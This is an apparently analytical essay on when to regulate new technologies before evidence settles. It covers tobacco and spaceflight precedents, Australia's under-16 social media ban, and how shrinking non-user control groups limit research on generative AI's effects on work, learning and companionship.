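The strongest reason to distrust a call for more evidence is that industries have used such calls to put off regulation. Bommasani and colleagues recount how researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. American cigarette packs carried no health warning until 1966, and the first one said only that smoking "may be hazardous". ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming quite accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

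S. J. Green headed research at British American Tobacco and helped run its campaign before breaking with the company. Casper and colleagues quote him as saying, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

Green's "always" is too strong. The British government demanded proof about genetically modified crops, got it within about five years and acted on it. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also imperfect precedents for a technology whose effects nobody yet knows, because in both cases the evidence existed and the companies misrepresented it. More research would not have solved that problem. These cases are better arguments for making companies disclose what they know than for acting before there is evidence.

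A fair way to judge a call for evidence is to ask whether the person making it supports collecting that evidence. Someone who opposes a ban until the data are in is consistent if they also back mandatory reporting and independent trials. It is reasonable to be suspicious if they oppose both measures.

A good safety record can also mislead without anyone lying. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that these successes made engineers less attentive to warnings. By the same statistics as the rule of three, nine safe flights only rule out a risk above about 28% per flight. For rare disasters, a short record without accidents is very weak evidence of safety.

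### Acting on less evidence

Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias, who runs a laboratory on technology and society at Cornell University, proposed in *Science* in 2025 that policymakers should require less evidence before they try something. According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, they describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and leave it to academics who lack the money or data to do it quickly. Good causal evidence then arrives late, governments can't regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the research that would provide it.

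Orben and Matias propose a system of "minimum viable evidence". A panel of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence researchers need before they may start testing a remedy, such as a changed design, while they continue to study the harm. This threshold would fall if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests.

Testing a remedy early also tests what is causing the harm. If removing a feature from a random half of users improves their sleep, researchers have evidence that the feature was disrupting it. The falling threshold would also stop companies from profiting by withholding data. But companies and researchers will disagree about what counts as obstruction, and a panel under political pressure might set the threshold very low for an unpopular company. The proposal is easiest to defend if passing the threshold leads to a trial that someone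 can stop, rather than directly to a permanent rule.

They also want public registries where people can report harms from digital products, similar to the crash data already used to improve car safety. A registry can alert researchers to a problem nobody had thought to study. It can't show how common the problem is, since some people don't report and others blame the product for something it didn't cause. Media coverage can also increase the number of reports when harm hasn't increased.

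### The case against early control

Adam Thierer, a critic of precautionary regulation, would probably regard much of this as a disguised form of control. He complains that scholars who call for "anticipatory" or "upstream" governance rarely explain in detail how it would work. He objects to more specific proposals, such as a federal robotics agency, because they target hypothetical harms.

He also thinks that people adapt. Technologies change society, but society pushes back and reshapes them, so he thinks optimists and pessimists are both wrong to see governments as powerless. He sees governments moving from binding law towards looser tools, such as guidelines and voluntary standards, for many new technologies.

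His argument is strongest where the harm is modest or people can easily stop using the technology, which probably covers most new products. If a fitness app turns out to be useless, its users will delete it. His argument is weaker where the people harmed aren't the ones choosing, or where people adapt only after irreversible damage. It also isn't an argument against measurement, because people can adapt to a harm only if they notice it, and some harms, like the effect of television on voter turnout, took economists half a century to measure.

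### Commercial spaceflight

A 2004 law barred the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, starting a legal "learning period" that has lasted more than twenty years. The agency still protects people on the ground, but it may restrict a design or practice to protect those on board only after that design or practice has caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. Companies must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

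The ban was meant to let companies try different designs before regulators settled on one. Congress set it to last eight years, extended it in 2012 and 2015, and, after several short stopgaps, extended it again in May 2024, to January 2028.

For most of that time there was little evidence to learn from, because no company flew a paying passenger into space under an American licence until July 2021, almost nine years after the ban should have ended. The original deadline was set in years, although the amount of evidence depended on how many flights took place. Even 100 flights without a death would rule out only a risk above about 3% per flight, and nobody would accept a 3% risk from an airline.

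The clearest lesson came from the October 2014 breakup of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, which killed the co-pilot during a test flight over California. Federal investigators found that he had unlocked the movable tail too early, and that the builder, Scaled Composites, had not protected the craft against this single human error. They asked the FAA to create a database of lessons from such mishaps. They would have investigated the crash even without a learning period. A year later, Congress extended the ban on FAA rules for the safety of people on board.

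The ban on early rules for passenger spaceflight was defensible. Spaceplanes and capsules fail in different ways, so early rules could easily have suited one and hampered the other, and the passengers were mostly wealthy volunteers who had received a warning. The mistake was to postpone the rules without requiring companies to share what they learned. A better law would have made them report every malfunction from the first flight and would have ended the ban after a set number of flights. Without such conditions, a learning period delays rules without ensuring that regulators learn anything, and the companies that benefit have a strong incentive to ask for an extension.

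### Australia's social media ban

Australia, by contrast, made the rule first. In November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill, parliament voted to require social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no fines. The ban took effect on 10 December 2025, and in January 2026 the government said platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

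Researchers disagreed about the evidence for a ban, and more than 140 experts had signed an open letter against one. But the law requires an independent review within two years of the ban taking effect, and the country's online safety regulator recruited outside academics to study the effects. The year between the vote and the ban also left time to collect baseline data.

The ban covers the whole class, so studying it can show what changes when none of a teenager's friends are online, or at least when fewer of them are. Experiments on individual teenagers can't show this.

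Australia's ban is hard to evaluate because it began for every child in the country on the same day, which left no control group. Researchers could compare Australians with children in New Zealand, but anything else that changed in only one of the two countries would confuse the result. They could also compare Australians who had just turned 16 when the ban began with those who were slightly younger. Those groups are more alike, but a child who turned 16 in January 2026 lost only a few weeks of access, so the comparison would reveal little about long-term effects. Children who get round the ban will also make any measured difference smaller, as contamination does in a trial.

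Parliament could have avoided some of this by starting the ban in different regions at different times. Parents in the later regions might have objected, and platforms would have had to check where children lived as well as how old they were. But the review could then have compared Australian children with other Australian children, at least until the ban reached every region.

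## How much can still be learned about generative AI before habits and rules settle?

Software developers took up generative AI early, and they are the clearest example of how researchers can lose a control group while still using it. The evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial with developers in early 2025 and got a usable result. When it repeated the trial a few months later, many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI.

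### METR's two trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks of about two hours that their projects needed. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI, so each developer served as their own control.

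The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

In a note on how it had presented the result, METR said it suspected the slowdown might not hold for future models or other ways of working. It was more confident that people misjudge how much AI helps them. An outside re-analysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, supports METR's caution about the slowdown. If the effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeat trials could plausibly find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI, even if AI did not improve.

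The second trial began in August 2025 with better tools and more people. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these estimates:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
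| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR believes that the true time savings were larger and calls the new data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken.

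Holding back tasks can shrink the estimated saving a good deal. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take two hours either way, and the other half take five hours without AI and two with it. Over all the tasks, AI cuts the average from 3.5 hours to 2, a saving of 43%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 33%, and if the developer holds back all of them, it falls to zero.

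METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which could explain the refusals. It concluded from interviews and surveys that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed. METR can't separate the two effects with its data, because the pay fell for everyone while the tools were improving. Offering the old rate to a random half of the new recruits would have helped to separate them. If pay was a large part of the problem, a better-funded study could still find developers willing to work without AI.

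### What METR tried next

METR listed six other ways to study the question. Three of them still need people to work without AI:

- running shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay
- giving everyone the same fixed task
- assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which stops them from holding back tasks but makes recruiting harder and needs more people

The other three were analysing records of how people use AI, asking them better questions, and testing AI systems on their own.

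METR has since published several of these kinds of work. In February 2026, METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with a coding agent to estimate how much time the agent saved them. The estimated savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used it. METR treats this as an upper limit on overall savings, since people don't use an agent for everything.

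METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents estimated the gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although a METR trial from around that time had found that AI slowed down a different group of developers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards enthusiasts. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates.

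The survey also suggests how much it might cost to hire a control group. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model guess the salaries.

The tasks AI can complete are also getting longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. At METR's original rate, paying someone to do a 27-hour task without AI would cost about $4,000, compared with $300 for a typical task in the first trial.

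The newest design has no group without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a METR pilot published on 30 November, gave every participant eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Researchers can run such an experiment at any time because nobody has to give up AI, but it can't show how long the task would take without AI.

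AI companies hold some of the best evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on how much AI speeds up its research. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore cannot see most of that evidence, much as cities could not see Uber's trip records.

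### Who still does without AI

Few other groups have gone as far as software developers. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the survey's latest national figure. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the survey down by firm size. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports on Gallup's polls of employees. The figures for children come from two 2025 Pew Research Center surveys, and the figure for students comes from the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. All the other figures are American.

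| Group | Share using AI | What researchers can still compare |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses (October 2026) | 24.6% | Firms that adopt at different times |
| Businesses with 250 or more employees (October 2026) | 40.7% | The same, for a shorter time |
| Employees, daily (third quarter of 2026) | 16% | Workers who get a new tool with workers who wait for it |
| Employees, at least a few times a year (third quarter of 2026) | 53% | Light users with heavy users |
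| Teenagers, chatbots (autumn 2025) | 64% | Schools with different rules |
| British undergraduates (published 2025) | 92% | One kind of AI with another |
| Children of 12 or under, chatbots, by parents' reports (2025) | 8% | Nearly everything, including a baseline |

The British figure had been 66% a year earlier. If undergraduates in a trial's control group used AI at the 2025 rate, the trial would need more than 150 times as many participants as one whose control group didn't use AI.

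Estimates of adoption depend heavily on whether a survey asks if people use AI or how much they use it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The executives who used it regularly did so for only about an hour and a half a week. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in May, but for only 6.3% of all working hours. Many of these users have barely changed how they work, so they could still serve as a comparison for people who use AI all day.

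The Census Bureau has also changed its question twice in a year. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, then about its use in any business function. The share answering yes jumped from about 10% to about 18%, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Two months before that change, as Willison recalls, an investment firm had published a chart of the old series that seemed to show large companies giving up AI. On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence or SI", because of an executive order. Researchers therefore can't directly compare firms' AI use today with their use before AI agents became common.

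People who use AI also differ from those who don't. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that American employees who use AI were already more likely to have good jobs.

### What researchers have learned so far

The best early evidence came from a company that introduced an AI assistant gradually. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer support agents at a large software firm. The assistant read their chats with customers and suggested replies. Most of the agents who got the assistant did so at different times between late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare them with colleagues who did not have it yet.

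Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners gained far more, while the most experienced agents worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from it. A researcher who started late and measured the effect by taking the assistant away would have missed the benefit of this learning.

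The study was well timed because it began two years before ChatGPT, when nobody in the control group could have had a similar tool at home. But its early start also means that the AI it covers is much weaker than what firms now buy, so it is doubtful that its findings still hold.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used the same approach on more recent tools, with records of 300 million pieces of work at 718 firms from 2021 to March 2026. Legal checks, security approval and pilots took longer at some firms than at others, and the researchers argue that these delays had little to do with how fast each firm was growing. After a firm adopted AI agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code, but the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out a rise above 12%. Work was held up because colleagues took longer to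 review the code and sent more of it back. The researchers also found no significant effect on employment.

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial in which Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and randomly gave 400 of them two months of Claude Code, its own product. Six months after the trial began, those 400 had started 14% more projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Papers take a long time to write, so the result for papers may change.

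Many people in the control group of Anthropic's trial also used AI. For data analysis, 35% of them did, compared with 42% of the people given Claude Code. The gaps were 9 percentage points for data cleaning and 11 for checking results. The trial therefore measured what a free coding agent adds for someone who can already use a chatbot, and we can probably learn little from it about how AI as a whole has affected social science.

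In spring 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. This let researchers study what happens when people lose access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using their public activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Their first paper, in 2023, reported that the Italian programmers' output halved in the first two working days and then recovered. The block also led more people to use tools to get around it.

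In 2024 they repeated the analysis with more than 36,000 programmers, and the results were more complicated. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine work. The ban was a good natural experiment, but it lasted only a month, people could evade it, and most programmers had used ChatGPT for no more than four months when it began.

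### Schools and companions

School trials are useful because teachers can give an exam without AI, however many pupils use it at home. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some classes practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but scored 17% lower on an exam without it than pupils who had used only their books. The version that gave hints largely removed this harm.

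In 2024, World Bank researchers offered pupils in Nigeria six weeks of after-school lessons in which they practised English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. Test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, but the control group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional teaching. Both trials were too short to show what happens to pupils who use AI for homework throughout their schooling.

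Researchers know less about chatbot companions, which people use for friendship or romance. In 2025, OpenAI staff and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 adults talked to ChatGPT every day, with the topic and the use of text or voice assigned at random. The people who chose to use it most were lonelier at the end and socialized less with other people. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, and lonely people may have talked to it more. The Pittsburgh Internet study in the 1990s had the same problem.

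Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant difference between the groups' social lives. By the usual power formula, a simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is large for ten minutes a day. Both trials studied adults, although lawmakers worry most about teenagers.

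### Young workers' jobs

Three studies published in 2026 give different impressions of whether AI is taking young people's jobs. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no clear fall in the total number employed. According to a November report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

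These findings conflict less than they seem to, because hiring can fall for years before the number of employees does. But all three studies lack a good control group. ChatGPT reached most of the world at once, in November 2022, so researchers can't compare countries that got it early with countries that got it late. They compare occupations instead, which differ in other ways. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. If those changes reduced young programmers' employment, the American figure overstates AI's effect. The Canadian result makes that explanation more plausible, at least for Canada.

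Companies report that AI has had hardly any effect on employment. Tabarrok notes that the Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI had changed their total employment. In the winter of 2023–24, 94.6% reported no change, and two years later 95.7% did. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also reported no effect over the past three years. Most firms barely used AI in that period, so we can learn little from these answers about the minority that used it heavily.

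Waiting harms research on jobs less than research on learning or companionship. Payroll records from 2022 will survive, but nobody has comparable records of how well ten-year-olds wrote then or whom they confided in.

### The rules so far

Governments have started to write rules, and several have already postponed or narrowed them. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025, and its duties for companies that make general-purpose models began that August. Rules for "high-risk" uses, including software that screens job applicants or marks exams, were due in August 2026. The EU has since amended the act to start these rules in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

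The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were not ready, but it still gives researchers 16 more months to study hiring and exam software before the rules apply. The rules will start on the same day in all 27 countries, which leaves no European control group.

American states have regulated generative AI at different times. California's law on safety disclosures by developers of the most advanced models took effect in January 2026, and New York's version takes effect in January 2027. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both chatbot laws require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind some or all users that they are talking to a machine.

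Legislators wrote the laws on companion chatbots after parents had sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides, but before anyone had published a sizeable randomised trial on teenagers. Acting that early is defensible, since the rules are cheap and easy to change. California's law will also produce some evidence, because from July 2027 companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But the reports will have no comparison group, and the first will arrive 18 months after the law took effect.

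Because state laws differ, researchers could compare teenagers in states that have laws on AI companions with teenagers elsewhere. Companies may weaken this comparison by applying the strictest state's rules nationwide.

Federal preemption would replace differing state AI laws with a single rule. As with ride-hailing in Texas, this would suit the companies but leave no places with different rules to compare. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a proposed national law to override them. The order said the proposal should spare state laws on child safety, so state laws on AI companions are probably safer than the rest.

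Britain has not passed a general AI law. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants international principles to come before a dedicated British bill, according to Business Quarter, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September.

### Is it nearly too late?

The pessimistic view is that the time to gather evidence on generative AI before habits settle has almost run out. METR's second trial and the figures for British undergraduates support this view. Researchers can no longer easily find a typical group of programmers or students who don't use AI, and in both groups the change took about two years.

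On the other view, each new kind of system gives researchers another chance to gather evidence before habits settle. Autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are the best current example. Anthropic found that 20% of the quantitative social scientists it surveyed used coding agents regularly in March 2026 and 40% did in October. If use follows a logistic curve through those two points, it will pass 85% in early 2028, and until then researchers will have a reasonable mix of users and non-users to study. The same calculation for AI use by American businesses, from the Census figures for November 2025 and October 2026, gives 50% around the end of 2028 and 85% in 2032. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and a striking new product could speed up adoption. But the estimates suggest that researchers have perhaps a year to study agents among academics and several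 years to study AI in ordinary firms.

New comparisons keep appearing, as the optimists say, but comparing new AI with old answers a narrower question than comparing AI with no AI. METR's November pilot, for example, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. Researchers could in principle test each new model against the last and multiply the gains, but they would also need one trial of some model against no AI on the same task. The early studies suggest that using AI changes how people perform without it. The support workers kept some of what they had learned from their assistant, and the Turkish pupils did worse once theirs was gone. People who have used chatbots for three years bring such changes into a trial of AI agents, whichever group they join.

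Researchers have probably lost most of the chance to measure what the first chatbots did to the skills and habits of adults in rich countries, beyond what the early trials caught. They can still measure the effect of agents on firms, and Europe's long delay gives them time to measure the effects of hiring software before the rules begin. They have the most left to learn from children under 12, few of whom used chatbots in 2025. A baseline survey of these children's reading, friendships and attention would cost little compared with any of the trials above, but it will be impossible to collect in a few years.
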